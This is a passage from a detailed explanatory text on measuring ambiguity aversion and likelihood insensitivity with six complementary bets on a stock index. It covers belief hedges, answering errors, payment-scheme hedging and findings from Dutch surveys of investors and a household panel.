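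Personal characteristics explained very little of the variation in any of these studies. In the 30 countries, sex, age, grades, field of study and cultural attitudes accounted for about 3% of the variation between students. According to l'Haridon and colleagues, the figures were 2.6% in the American survey and between 2.2% and 5.4% in the Dutch one. They strongly suspect that noise is the reason these figures are so low. But their statistical model already separates lasting differences between students from errors that vary from one answer to the next, so such errors cannot fully explain why the 3% is so low. Either some students erred in the same direction throughout, or attitudes to ambiguity have little to do with age, sex and education.

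They attribute the inconsistency partly to the urns. Outside a laboratory, people almost never choose between fully known odds and odds that someone has conspicuously kept hidden, and they may have no settled view of such a choice. l'Haridon and colleagues recommend studying natural sources of uncertainty instead. Their experiment used only urns, so it cannot show that people would answer more consistently about shares or the weather. Attitudes also do not necessarily carry over from one source to another, as Li and colleagues found when they compared an urn with a medical choice.

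Urns let researchers control respondents' beliefs. Two people who give 0.35 and 0.50 for a colour in a two-colour urn almost certainly differ in their attitude to ambiguity or in how carefully they answered, because neither has reason to think one colour more likely. If they gave these answers for a rise in the stock index, the first might simply expect a fall. The three-likelihood method would not work for the stock index, because researchers cannot know which market events a particular respondent considers 10%, 50% or 90% likely.

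## Measuring both without knowing a person's beliefs

Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* that natural events, such as a rise in the Amsterdam stock index, usually have no symmetry that shows what people believe. Past returns are a poor substitute for beliefs. Between 1999 and 2019, the index gained more than 10% in 24% of six-month periods and lost more than 5% in 28%. When von Gaudecker and colleagues asked respondents how often each had happened, the average answers were 31% and 22%. The average respondent wrongly thought large gains had been more common than large losses, and her expectations for the next six months may have been different again. Asking people what they expect is also a problem, because separate estimates, like those of the options traders, often add up to more than 100%.

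Baillon, Huang and colleagues avoid having to measure a person's beliefs by choosing the bets so that those beliefs cancel out of the calculation.

### Six bets on one index

The Dutch survey asked about how much €1,000 invested in the Amsterdam index would be worth in six months. Two cut-offs, €950 and €1,100, divide the possible values into three bands. Each band is a single event, and each pair of bands is a composite event. The wording of the six bets comes from *Online Appendix Accompanying: The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2022).

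| €20 if the investment is worth | Below €950 | €950 to €1,100 | Above €1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than €1,100 | – | – | wins |
| less than €950 | wins | – | – |
| between €950 and €1,100 | – | wins | – |
| €1,100 or less | wins | wins | – |
| €950 or more | – | wins | wins |
| less than €950 or more than €1,100 | wins | – | wins |

Every composite event is the exact complement of a single event, so the six bets form three pairs for the complement test.

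The researcher finds the matching probability for each bet from the survey's series of choices between the index and the wheel of fortune. For example, someone who chooses the wheel at 50% and then the index at 10%, 30% and 40% has a matching probability between 0.40 and 0.50, which the researcher records as 0.45. The six bets take 18 to 24 choices in total.

The researcher then calculates two averages. The average matching probability of the three single events is m_s, and that of the three composite events is m_c. The two indices are

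b = 1 − m_c − m_s

a = 1 − 3(m_c − m_s).

The formula for b averages the three complement tests. The formula for a compares how much more a person values the composite events than the single ones with how much more likely they are. Her ambiguity-neutral probabilities for the three bands must add up to 1, so they average 1/3, and those for the composite events average 2/3. A neutral person's two averages therefore differ by 1/3, and a is the share of this difference missing from the respondent's answers. If she values composite and single events the same on average, a is 1.

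The formulas recover the attitudes of all the invented people from earlier sections, including the three who answered 0.45 for a gain in the index.

| | m_s | m_c | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who is neutral | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, who takes ten points off every bet | 0.233 | 0.567 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Carla, who moves a quarter of the way from 50% | 0.458 | 0.542 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Investor X | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
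| Investor Y | 0.383 | 0.517 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The table does not mention what any of them believes about the index, because their beliefs make no difference.

### Why the beliefs cancel

Investor Y's matching probabilities follow the line m(E) = 0.25 + 0.4 P(E). Suppose Y is first pessimistic about large gains and gives the three events in the table below probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. After good news, Y changes them to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

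| Event | P before | m before | P after | m after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above €1,100 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| Below €950 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| €950 to €1,100 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| €1,100 or less | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| €950 or more | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.7 | 0.53 |
| Below €950 or above €1,100 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.61 |

The news changes four of Y's six answers, some by as much as 0.16, but the increases and decreases cancel out. The matching probabilities still add up to 1.15 for the single events and 1.55 for the composite events. So m_s stays at 0.383 and m_c at 0.517, which again gives b = 0.10 and a = 0.60.

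The same happens for any straight line m = c + sP. Averaging it over the single events, whose probabilities average 1/3, and over the composite events, whose probabilities average 2/3, gives

m_s = c + s/3

m_c = c + 2s/3.

The difference m_c − m_s is s/3, so the formula for a gives 1 − s. The sum is 2c + s, so the formula for b gives 1 − 2c − s. These are the values c and s imply for the two indices, and neither contains a probability.

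If a researcher used the historical frequencies as Y's beliefs and fitted a line to the six answers, they would estimate a at 0.58 before the news and 0.91 after it. Y would seem to have become much less sensitive, even though only Y's expectations had changed.

*Belief Hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) generalised the idea. A belief hedge is a set of events chosen so that a person's unknown beliefs about them cancel out. This happens if every possible outcome belongs to the same number of events. If there are n events and each outcome belongs to k of them, the events' probabilities add up to k whatever the person believes, because the sum counts each outcome's probability k times. Their average is therefore k/n. The average is 1/3 for the three single events, which cover each outcome once, and 2/3 for the three composite events, which cover each outcome twice.

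An event and its complement are the smallest useful belief hedge. Together they cover each outcome once, so their probabilities average 1/2, which is enough to estimate b. Estimating a requires two hedges with different averages, because a is a slope and one point does not determine a slope.

A researcher could also use other designs, such as one with four bands. The bets would be on the four single bands, whose probabilities average 1/4, and the four sets of three bands, whose probabilities average 3/4. Index a would then be 1 minus twice the difference between the average answers. An answer that was 0.10 too high would shift a by only 0.05, compared with 0.10 in the six-bet design, because the two averages are further apart and more answers go into each. However, this design needs two more bets, and its bands are less likely on average, which creates a problem if some of them seem almost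 impossible.

Respondents can also exploit the hedge. If each of the six questions is equally likely to count, someone who always bets on the index has exactly a 50% chance of winning, wherever the index ends up. As with a single pair of bets, this can make an ambiguity-averse person look less averse. Von Gaudecker and colleagues expect such hedging to be less likely in their survey because the survey selects in advance which question counts.

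### The Amsterdam averages

The formulas can be applied to the average answers of the 2,177 Dutch panel members whom von Gaudecker and colleagues studied.

| Band | Single event | Its complement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above €1,100 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Below €950 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| €950 to €1,100 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.427 | 0.500 | 0.927 |

Hence

b = 1 − 0.500 − 0.427 ≈ 0.07

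a = 1 − 3 × (0.500 − 0.427) ≈ 0.78.

Both formulas only add and subtract answers, so calculating them from the averages gives the same result as calculating them for each set of answers and then averaging. Rounding could put each of the six averages off by up to 0.005. These errors count in full towards a but only by a third towards b, so the published figures are consistent with values of a from 0.75 to 0.81 and of b from 0.06 to 0.08.

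On average, these respondents were slightly ambiguity-averse and responded very weakly to likelihood. Composite events are on average twice as likely as single ones (2/3 versus 1/3), but respondents valued them only 17% more. The averages also show the two parts of the fourfold pattern that concern gains, without any information about beliefs. The average matching probability was 0.43 for single events, which is above their average likelihood and indicates ambiguity seeking, and 0.50 for composite events, which is below theirs and indicates aversion.

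A survey with only one pair of complementary bets would have produced a b of 0.12, 0.08 or 0.02, depending on the pair. All three values would be the same if everyone's answers lay on straight lines. Some of the difference may come from inconsistent answers, and even the averages show a sign of inconsistency. On average, respondents valued a bet on the middle band at 0.56 but a bet on "€1,100 or less" at 0.52, although the second bet wins whenever the first does.

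The six answers also contain information about beliefs. If a person's answers lie on a straight line with slope s = 1 − a, her probability for a single event E is

P(E) = ½ − [m(not E) − m(E)] / (2s).

For Y before the news, the formula correctly gives a probability of ½ − (0.57 − 0.33)/0.8 = 0.2 for a value above €1,100. But if we treat the Amsterdam averages as one person's answers, it gives 14% for a value above €1,100, 5% for one below €950 and 82% for the middle band, whereas the respondents' average estimates of past frequencies were 31%, 22% and 47%. Expectations may differ from memories of the past, but the formula also divides by the slope, which the indices do not. The slope is only 0.22 here, so small errors in the answers become large errors in the calculated beliefs.

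### Papers that report half of b

Published values of b are not always on the same scale. Von Gaudecker and colleagues multiply the formula by one half, so their index runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and they call it α. This α is not the weight on the worst prior in the alpha-maxmin model. On their scale, the index for the Amsterdam averages is about 0.04 instead of 0.07.

A single paper can use both scales. Henkel defines b as the average of P(E) − m(E), which is the halved version, but his formula for calculating it is 1 − m_c − m_s, which is twice as large. A reader can tell which scale a paper uses by calculating the index for someone who gives every bet a matching probability of 0, which is 1 on the full scale and 0.5 on the halved one.

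The scale affects comparisons between studies. A regression coefficient for the halved index, α, is twice the coefficient for b, because one unit of α is two units of b. Index a has the same scale in both papers, although von Gaudecker and colleagues call it ℓ. The limit |b| ≤ a from the alpha-maxmin model with ε-contamination becomes |α| ≤ ℓ/2 in their notation.

### What the method assumes

*Belief Hedges* presents the indices as valid under all popular theories of ambiguity. The indices do not require people to treat known chances according to expected utility theory, or to calculate an expected utility for each prior and then combine the results, as in the smooth model. According to Henkel, the only assumptions about preferences are that a person can rank all the bets, that her ranking is transitive and monotone, and that every event has a matching probability. There must also be enough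 events to choose from, and none of the chosen events may have a probability close to 0 or 1.

Each single event lies inside two composite events, so set monotonicity gives six inequalities. Adding them up shows that m_s cannot exceed m_c, and therefore that a cannot exceed 1. A respondent whose a is above 1 must have violated set monotonicity at least once, but a respondent can also violate it for one pair of events and still have an a of 1 or less.

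The ban on near-impossible events is more important than it looks. Suppose Y regards a value below €950 as impossible. A bet on it has a matching probability of 0, and a bet on "€950 or more" has one of 1. To Y, "€1,100 or less" is now the same bet as "between €950 and €1,100", and "less than €950 or more than €1,100" is the same bet as "more than €1,100". The answers within each of these pairs are equal, so they drop out of m_c − m_s. What remains is (1 − 0)/3, and the formula gives

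a = 1 − 3 × 1/3 = 0.

The survey would record Y as fully sensitive, although Y's true a is 0.60. It would do the same for anyone who regards one of the three bands as impossible, however weakly their answers respond to likelihood in the other two. Index b is less distorted, at two thirds of its true value, or 0.067 for Y.

Most people's answers follow a curve that is steep near 0 and 1 rather than jumping at those points, so the cancellation is only approximate. The bettor on the French CAC 40 index, whose curve Baillon and colleagues use to illustrate *Source Theory*, shows how much this can matter. If he answered the six questions exactly as his curve implies, the formulas would give the following results for different beliefs.

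| His probabilities for the three bands | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| 2%, 49%, 49% | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Ordinary differences in belief change the insensitivity index *a* by several hundredths, which is small compared with the differences between people. If a band has only a 2% chance, *a* falls by about a third, because the steep parts of the curve make the respondent look more sensitive to events in the middle range than he is. Baillon and colleagues report that insensitivity can usually be assumed for matching probabilities between about 0.05 and 0.95. That range covers most events a survey would ask about, but the curve may not be straight within it.

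Von Gaudecker and colleagues cite a result from *Belief Hedges* that makes the formulas meaningful even when the true curve is not a straight line. If the answers obey set monotonicity, the indices equal those of the best-fitting line, found by choosing the line and the three belief probabilities that together come closest to the six answers. The researcher therefore doesn't need to know the curve's true shape. However, the probabilities that fit best need not be the ones by which the CAC 40 bettor ranks events, which is why his results vary down the table.

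### Choosing the cut-offs

A researcher therefore needs cut-offs that give every band a reasonable chance in nearly every respondent's view. Von Gaudecker and colleagues used past returns as a guide. Historically, the value was above €1,100 in 24% of cases, below €950 in 28% and in between in 48%. The cut-offs are not symmetrical around €1,000 because a gain of more than 10% was about as common as a loss of more than 5%. The respondents' own estimates of these frequencies were also far from 0 and 1, on average.

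Historical frequencies do not need to match anyone's beliefs for this purpose. The method still works if a respondent thinks a band with a historical frequency of 24% has a 15% or a 40% chance, whereas a calculation that used the frequency as her belief would bias the estimate of a. But some respondents may regard a large fall as practically impossible even if the average respondent does not, and a survey that uses the same cut-offs for everyone cannot adjust for them. The middle band has to be wider for a more volatile asset or a longer period, or almost all of the probability will lie in the other two.

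The bands must also cover every possible value exactly once. In the Dutch survey, an investment worth exactly €950 belongs to the middle band, so the complement of "less than €950" is "€950 or more". In the first round in November 2018, the cut-offs were €951 and €1,101, to allow for the roughly 0.1% a savings account would have paid over six months. The researchers later dropped this adjustment because savings accounts paid almost nothing.

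Researchers can check whether the cut-offs matter by giving the same people two sets. Henkel did this with bets on the change in temperature from one day to the next. In one set, the middle band ran from a fall of 1.8°C to a rise of 1.8°C, and in the other from a fall of 1°C to a rise of 1.5°C. Narrowing the middle band changes the probability of every event, but if the assumptions hold, a person's indices should stay the same apart from errors in the answers. Henkel used the repeated measurements to estimate the size of those errors.

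### What a seventh event does to the hedge

The Dutch survey began with a bet outside the six, which paid €20 if the investment was worth more than €1,000. Von Gaudecker and colleagues added it because this event is the most intuitive and gives respondents an easy start. The event also allows two extra checks of set monotonicity, since it contains "more than €1,100" and lies inside "€950 or more".

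But the seven events together are not a belief hedge. The first six cover every outcome three times, and the seventh covers only gains, so a gain now counts four times and any other outcome three times. The average probability of the seven events is

[3 + P(gain)] / 7,

which depends on how likely the respondent thinks a gain is. Suppose a researcher estimated b by doubling the average matching probability of all seven events and subtracting the result from 1. If Y thought a gain had a 40% chance before the good news and a 65% chance after it, the estimate would fall from 0.11 to 0.08, although Y's attitude had not changed.

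A simple remedy is to leave the seventh answer out of the formulas, and another is to add an eighth bet on "€1,000 or less", so that every outcome counts four times. In their main analysis, von Gaudecker and colleagues instead estimate each person's attitudes and beliefs together from all seven answers, treating the probability of a gain as one more unknown. Because the seventh answer comes with this extra unknown, it adds little information about a or b. When they repeated the analysis without the seventh event, the distributions of the estimates barely changed. They had also sorted respondents into four groups, and 93% stayed in the same group.

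## How answering errors distort the two measures

The six-bet formulas remove the effect of a person's beliefs from the indices, but not the effect of careless answers. Suppose three respondents, Gus, Hana and Ivo, never read which event a bet is about. Gus switches from betting on the index to betting on the wheel at 50% in every choice list. Hana always bets on the wheel, and Ivo always bets on the index. In the Dutch survey's chain of choices, Hana's matching probabilities would be between 0 and 0.01 and Ivo's between 0.99 and 1.

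| | Every matching probability | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gus, who always stops at 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Hana, who always takes the wheel | 0.005 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Ivo, who always takes the index | 0.995 | −0.99 | 1 |

Gus is neutral according to b, Hana is extremely averse and Ivo is extremely ambiguity-seeking. All three are completely insensitive according to a, as is anyone who gives the same answer to every question. Someone who reads every question but has no idea about the index might also answer 50% throughout, as Gus did.

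Most inattention is only occasional. Suppose a respondent loses concentration on a share λ of the questions, and her answers to those questions average 0.5 whatever the event. On average, the formulas then give

measured a = a + λ(1 − a)

measured b = (1 − λ)b.

If Anna, who is neutral, stops paying attention on three questions out of ten, her insensitivity index a rises from 0 to 0.30. With the same lapse rate, Investor X, whose true indices are both 0.10, gets an insensitivity index a of 0.37 and an aversion index b of 0.07. Lapses therefore look like insensitivity and hide some of the aversion. Errors that are as likely to be too high as too low do not change the average of either index, but they make individual values less reliable.

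### How often answers break set monotonicity

Researchers can detect errors without knowing anyone's beliefs by checking set monotonicity, the rule that an event should not have a lower matching probability than an event it contains. The Dutch survey has eight pairs of events in which one contains the other, and respondents broke the rule in 14% of them on average. Von Gaudecker and colleagues counted a violation only when the whole interval for the narrower event's matching probability lay above the interval for the wider event's, so rounding cannot explain these cases. Someone who tossed a coin at every choice would break the rule in about 39% of pairs, so respondents were far from answering at random. Still, 55% of respondents broke it at least once in each wave.

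The violation rate depended on the pair of events. While 10% of respondents valued a bet on "less than €950" above a bet on "€1,100 or less", 24% valued a bet on the middle band above a bet on "€1,100 or less". Respondents believed that the middle band had been about twice as common in the past as a value below €950, so they saw a smaller difference in frequency between the events in the second pair. Across all pairs, violations were rarer when a respondent thought the wider event had been much more common than the narrower one. This is consistent with each answer being a true value plus a random error, because a small error can reverse the order of two values only if they are close.

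A violation can therefore reflect insensitivity as well as carelessness. Suppose investors X and Y both give "€1,100 or less" an 80% chance and the middle band a 50% chance. Without errors, X would answer 0.72 and 0.45, and Y would answer 0.57 and 0.45. If each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10, X puts the two bets in the wrong order about 3% of the time and Y about 20% of the time. Y does so more often, despite being just as careful, because insensitivity puts Y's answers closer together.

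An a above 1 is a more serious violation because it means that a person valued single events more than composite ones on average. *Online Appendix for Ambiguity Attitudes for Real-World Sources* (Anantanasuwong, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 295 Dutch investors who answered the six questions for each of four assets. For each asset, between 22% and 26% of the investors had an a above 1, and 20% still had an average a above 1 across the four assets. In the Dutch panel, von Gaudecker and colleagues find an a above 1 for a quarter of the sample when they use the plain formulas.

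Gus, Hana and Ivo pass all of these checks. Two equal answers never violate set monotonicity, and a = 1 is still allowed.

### Why a suffers more than b

An error in any one of the six answers changes a three times as much as b. If all six answers contain independent errors with a standard deviation of σ, the resulting errors in the indices have standard deviations of

√6 × σ ≈ 2.4σ for a

√6 × σ / 3 ≈ 0.8σ for b.

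Von Gaudecker and colleagues estimate an average σ of about 0.10 in the Dutch panel. Errors of that size would typically move a by 0.24 and b by 0.08. The error in a is large, since nearly all meaningful values of a lie between 0 and 1.

A habit that shifts every answer equally changes b but not a. If someone adds 0.05 to all six matching probabilities because she finds the wheel dull, the addition cancels out of a but lowers b by 0.10. She will probably find the wheel dull next time too, so her b will be stable even though it partly reflects her boredom with the wheel. Hana's b of 0.99 would be just as stable if she kept answering without reading the questions.

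In the investor survey, with all values included, random error accounts for about a quarter of the variation in b and about three quarters of the variation in a. The most common mistake Anantanasuwong and colleagues found on the choice lists was the one Hana made, taking the known odds in every row. When they excluded investors who took the same option in every row, average b fell but its consistency across assets stayed much the same, so a consistent b does not prove that people answered carefully.

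### Dropping invalid values

The simplest remedy is to discard values of a below 0 or above 1. Anantanasuwong and colleagues did this because values above 1 break set monotonicity, and values below 0, though possible, cannot represent an amount of perceived ambiguity. This left 794 of 1,180 values. The typical correlation between an investor's values of a for different assets rose from 0.16 to about 0.45, and the share of the variation due to error fell from three quarters to about half.

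Discarding extreme values normally lowers a correlation because it narrows the range of the data, so the rise suggests that the discarded values were mostly noise. However, Gus, Hana and Ivo remain in the sample, and each has a = 1 for every asset. People like them would raise the correlation even if their answers had nothing to do with the assets.

Screening assumes that values inside the limits are sound and that people whose values fall outside them do not have unusual attitudes. The second assumption is doubtful, because a small error can push someone with a true a near 0 or 1 over the limit. With a σ of 0.10, the measured value for a person with a true a of 0.90 would exceed 1 about a third of the time, and the value for X, with a true a of 0.10, would fall below 0 equally often. The value for Y, with a true a of 0.60, would fall outside the limits only about 6% of the time.

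Dropping such values also distorts the average. For people with a true a of 0.90, the remaining values average about 0.76, because the rule removes overestimates much more often than underestimates. Most investors in these surveys have a high a, so screening makes the sample look more sensitive than it is. In the investor survey, the median a for the Amsterdam index was 1 before screening and 0.89 after it. Both the removal of errors and the bias contributed to this fall, but the two medians alone do not show how much each contributed.

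A researcher could instead drop people who break set monotonicity. Dropping everyone with even one violation would remove more than half of the respondents in each wave of the Dutch panel. Excluding violators would also remove insensitive people more often than equally careful sensitive people, as the example of X and Y shows.

Response times can identify some of the careless people whose answers are consistent. Von Gaudecker and colleagues excluded a respondent's answers for a wave if she chose the same option every time and was among the fastest 15%. This rule removed only 2% of the data. It would catch Hana and Ivo only if they answered quickly, and it would never catch Gus, because he takes the index at some odds and the wheel at others. They also required at least two usable waves from each person. Adding back everyone they had left out increased the sample by 10% and barely changed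 the distributions of the estimates.

### A choice model with a random error term

Von Gaudecker and colleagues' main remedy is to keep inconsistent answers and estimate how much error they contain. Their model starts from the straight line that describes a person's matching probabilities in the neo-additive model,

m*(E) = τ₀ + τ₁P(E),

with the usual limits, so a lies between 0 and 1 and b cannot exceed a in size. The star marks the answer that the person would give without error. Her actual matching probability is

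m(E) = m*(E) + ε,

where the error ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. She gets a new error for each event. If σ is small, her answers stay close to the line, and if it is large, almost any answer is possible.

The chain of choices reveals only an interval for m(E), so the next step is to calculate how likely each interval is. For an interval from l to u, the probability is

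Φ((u − m*(E)) / σ) − Φ((l − m*(E)) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, Y's error-free answer for an event with a 30% chance is 0.37. If σ is 0.10, Y's choices will point to the interval from 0.30 to 0.40 with a probability of 38%, to the interval from 0.40 to 0.50 with 29%, and to the interval from 0.20 to 0.30 with 20%.

A computer multiplies these probabilities across the seven events in a wave and searches for the values of τ₀, τ₁, σ and the respondent's beliefs that maximize the product. The probabilities she assigns to the three bands must add up to 1, and none can be negative.

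Suppose a respondent's matching probabilities average 0.50 for the single events and 0.40 for the composite ones. The plain formula gives her an a of 1.30. The model limits a to at most 1, so it attributes her lower composite average to error and gives her a larger σ. With the plain formulas, people with more error tend to have a higher a (a correlation of 0.3), but this correlation disappears in the model's estimates. For respondents who obey set monotonicity and are not over-sensitive, the two methods agree almost perfectly.

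Estimates of *a* are more stable over time with the model than with the plain formulas. Von Gaudecker and colleagues used people's values of *a* from the first three waves to predict their values in the last three. The coefficient, which they interpret as a correlation, was 0.17 with the formulas and 0.36 with the model. In one wave they also asked about winter temperatures. The coefficient for predicting *a* for temperature from *a* for the stock index was 0.14 with the formulas and 0.35 with the model.

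Some of this improvement may come from confining a to the range from 0 to 1, which removes extreme values. But some respondents also answered one more question at the end of the survey, and the model had not used these answers. It predicted them substantially better than the plain formulas did, especially for people with a high a under those formulas. This is good evidence that some of what the formulas count as insensitivity is error.

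The median a is 0.82 with the formulas and 0.60 with the model. The lower figure depends partly on the model's restrictions. In four out of ten cases, the formulas imply that a respondent gives some event a probability below 0 or above 1. The model can bring these beliefs back into range by making the line steeper, which lowers a, or by attributing more of the variation in answers to error, which raises σ. If the true relationship is a curve, or the errors are not normal, the balance between these two adjustments may be wrong.

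A single wave also gives the model only seven intervals per person from which to estimate six unknowns (τ₀, τ₁, σ and three probabilities). It can therefore sometimes fit a random answer by assigning the person an unusual belief, and it then underestimates the error. The estimated σ is below 0.01 in a quarter of cases, which is very small given that 55% of people contradict themselves in any one wave. Von Gaudecker and colleagues get more information about each person by combining the waves, holding a, b and σ constant while letting beliefs change.

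Unlike screening, the model does not exclude anyone for inconsistency, but it provides little information about the attitudes of the people who make the most errors. When von Gaudecker and colleagues sorted respondents into groups, a fifth fell into one with an average σ of 0.29, about twice that of the other groups. These people broke set monotonicity in 25% of pairs. Their average age was 65, and 42% had no more than a lower secondary education, compared with 26% of the whole sample. Any method that gives less weight to noisy answers will therefore provide less information about older and less educated people.

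The model does not identify Gus, Hana and Ivo either. Their answers lie exactly on a flat line, so it gives them an a of 1 and almost no error.

### When only one question counts

A person who thinks about the payment rules may give answers that misrepresent her attitude. When only one question counts for payment, an ambiguity-averse person may hedge by betting on an event in one question and on its complement in another, and so look ambiguity-neutral.

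In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon and colleagues tested this with two bags, each holding two poker chips. The known bag held one red and one blue chip, and the unknown bag held an unknown combination of red and blue chips. A winning bet paid €10 from the known bag and €10.20 from the unknown one, so anyone who chose the known bag accepted a prize 20 cents smaller to avoid the unknown odds.

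One group picked a colour and then made a single choice between the bags. The other groups chose a bag for red and a bag for blue, and only one of the two choices counted. A subject in these groups who chose the unknown bag twice had a 50% chance of €10.20 whatever the bag contained, which is better than a 50% chance of €10 from the known bag. In the single-choice group, 50% took the known bag. In the group where a die decided after the draw which choice counted, 25.3% took the known bag both times.

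Baillon, Halevy and Li, in *Experimental Elicitation of Ambiguity Attitude Using the Random Incentive System*, propose drawing the paid question before subjects choose and before anyone resolves the ambiguity. This might prevent the hedging. Suppose a sealed envelope already contains either the red question or the blue one. If it contains the red question, only the answer about red matters, and an ambiguity-averse person does best to choose the known bag. The same is true for blue, so she should choose the known bag in both questions. This argument works only if she thinks about each possible envelope separately. If she notices that the envelope gives her a 50% chance of having the right colour, whichever chip comes out of the bag, the hedge still works.

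When subjects in the experiment took a sealed envelope before choosing, 28.7% chose the known bag both times. This share was not significantly different from the 25.3% who did so when the draw came later. The result surprised Baillon and colleagues, who had expected the envelopes to help.

Ordinary errors could explain part of the gap between these groups and the single-choice group, because someone who prefers the known bag must answer twice without error to choose it both times. If that person errs once in ten choices, they will take the known bag 90% of the time in a single choice, but only 81% of the time in both of two choices. If everyone chose at random, the figures would be 50% and 25%, very close to the actual results. Baillon and colleagues rule out purely random choice because the four possible pairs of answers were not equally common, but a mixture of errors and hedging remains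 possible. In a smaller follow-up with 215 subjects, the share who took the known bag was 11 percentage points lower with random payment, only weak evidence of an effect.

Aoyama and Hanaki (2024), in *Experimental Evaluation of Random Incentive System under Ambiguity*, repeated the main experiment at four Japanese universities, with at least 110 people in each group. They found no drop in ambiguity aversion.

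| Share revealing strict ambiguity aversion | Baillon and colleagues | Aoyama and Hanaki |
|---|---|---|
| A single choice | 50.0% | 35.5% |
| Two choices, paid question drawn before | 28.7% | 45.5% |
| Two choices, paid question drawn after | 25.3% | 40.5% |

None of the differences between the Japanese groups was statistically significant. The samples were large enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original one. Pooling the two studies gives 42%, 38% and 34%, but the studies' results differ so much that the pooled figures may not describe the students in either study well.

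Aoyama and Hanaki also ran an experiment that avoids the problem of needing two correct answers. Everyone answered a question about each of two colours, but only one group knew in advance which question would count. In that group, 56% chose the known odds in the red question when it counted, and 53% did so in the black question. In the other group, the figures were 62% and 65%, although hedging should have made them lower than in the first group. Aoyama and Hanaki suggest that their students treated each question separately more often than the students in the original study did, but did not test this explanation.

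The evidence does not show that drawing the question in advance stops hedging. The original study found hedging with and without the early draw, and the replication found none either way.

In the Dutch survey, the early draw is also meant to stop respondents from misreporting their preferences to get better offers. If a respondent takes the wheel at 50%, the next wheel offers only 10%, but if she takes the index, the next wheel offers 90%. Suppose she is neutral towards ambiguity, thinks the index has a 45% chance of gaining, and makes all four choices before the computer picks one of them. If she answers honestly, she has about a 46% chance of winning. If she first pretends to prefer the index and then takes the wheel at 90%, 70% and 60%, her chance is about 66%.

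The early draw prevents this because it covers every question the survey might ask. Von Gaudecker and colleagues showed respondents only a meaningless code for the drawn question, and respondents whose choices never led to that question answered it at the end. Their earlier choices could not change which question counted, so they gained nothing by choosing answers that led to questions with better odds.

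Hedging would push a towards 0, whereas carelessness pushes it towards 1. An ambiguity-averse person who hedged perfectly by combining all six bets would answer like someone who is neutral to ambiguity, with a and b both near 0. Most values of a in the Dutch panel are far above 0, so widespread perfect hedging is unlikely there, and von Gaudecker and colleagues report other evidence against a meaningful amount of hedging. Some hedging could still have lowered their estimates of b, which are close to 0 on average.

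## What surveys about financial assets have found

Two Dutch surveys used the six bets to measure both indices for financial assets. Anantanasuwong and colleagues asked 295 investors about four assets in a single sitting in spring 2018, so their data allow comparisons between assets. Von Gaudecker and colleagues allowed for comparisons over time by questioning 2,177 people up to six times between November 2018 and May 2021, mostly about the Amsterdam stock index.

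### Four assets in one sitting

Anantanasuwong and colleagues drew their respondents from a panel that represents the Dutch population. They focused on the members who owned funds, company shares, bonds or options, only about 15% of the panel, because they expected other people to find every investment highly ambiguous, with little difference from one investment to another. The typical investor was fairly old, male and well educated, and the median household had about €84,000 in financial wealth. A separate sample of 230 people without investments answered the same questions.

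The four assets were the Amsterdam index, the MSCI World index of international shares, Bitcoin and the shares of a company the respondent knew. Only 55% could name such a company, and the rest answered about Philips, a Dutch electronics company. Each bet ran for one month and had a prize of €15. The outer bands began at a rise or fall of 4% for the two indices, 8% for the company and 30% for Bitcoin, the most volatile of the four. One randomly chosen answer per person counted for real money.

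| Asset | Mean b | Mean a | Mean a, using only values from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar company | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Amsterdam index | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| MSCI World index | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Bitcoin | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Average ambiguity aversion differed little between assets. Respondents were somewhat more averse to the international index than to the familiar company, but a joint test did not reject the hypothesis that all four averages are equal (p = 0.057). Aversion varied far more between people than between assets. The standard deviation of b was about 0.5, and for a typical asset 58% of investors were averse, 30% were ambiguity-seeking and 12% were too close to neutral to classify.

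Insensitivity was high for every asset. For the Amsterdam index, the average investor valued the composite events only about 0.06 more than the single ones, while an ambiguity-neutral person would value them 0.33 more. The familiar company had the lowest insensitivity (a), and the choice of cut-offs probably does not explain this. If returns follow a bell curve with the volatilities that the researchers assumed, the company's middle band had about a 51% chance, compared with 64% for the indices and 70% for Bitcoin. That makes the company's bands the most evenly balanced, and for a curve like that of the CAC 40 bettor, more evenly balanced bands slightly raise the measured a.

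Respondents who answered about a company they had named also had an *a* 0.18 lower than those who answered about Philips. This comparison is weaker evidence that familiarity matters, because people who can name a company may also know more about investing or read the questions more carefully.

The time horizon may also matter. In a laboratory experiment, Baillon, Huang and colleagues found average values of a between 0.15 and 0.34 for the same Amsterdam index when the bets ran for 25 minutes. An index can move much more in a month, but the difference could also be due to the subjects, who were students rather than investors from a household panel.

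Investors who disliked betting on one asset usually disliked betting on the others. The correlations between their values of b for different assets ranged from 0.62 to 0.74. The correlations for a were lower, from 0.35 to 0.55, even after the researchers removed values below 0 and above 1. Anantanasuwong and colleagues take this as support for models in which ambiguity aversion is a single taste, while perceived ambiguity varies from source to source.

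Error explains part of the contrast, because it affects a more than b and so lowers a's correlations. The researchers split the variation in a into a part common to all four assets (43%), a part specific to the familiar company or Bitcoin (9%), and error (46%). Differences between the assets' averages made up the rest. The specific part may be an underestimate, because each person had only one value of a per asset, so a real difference in how someone saw one asset can be counted as error.

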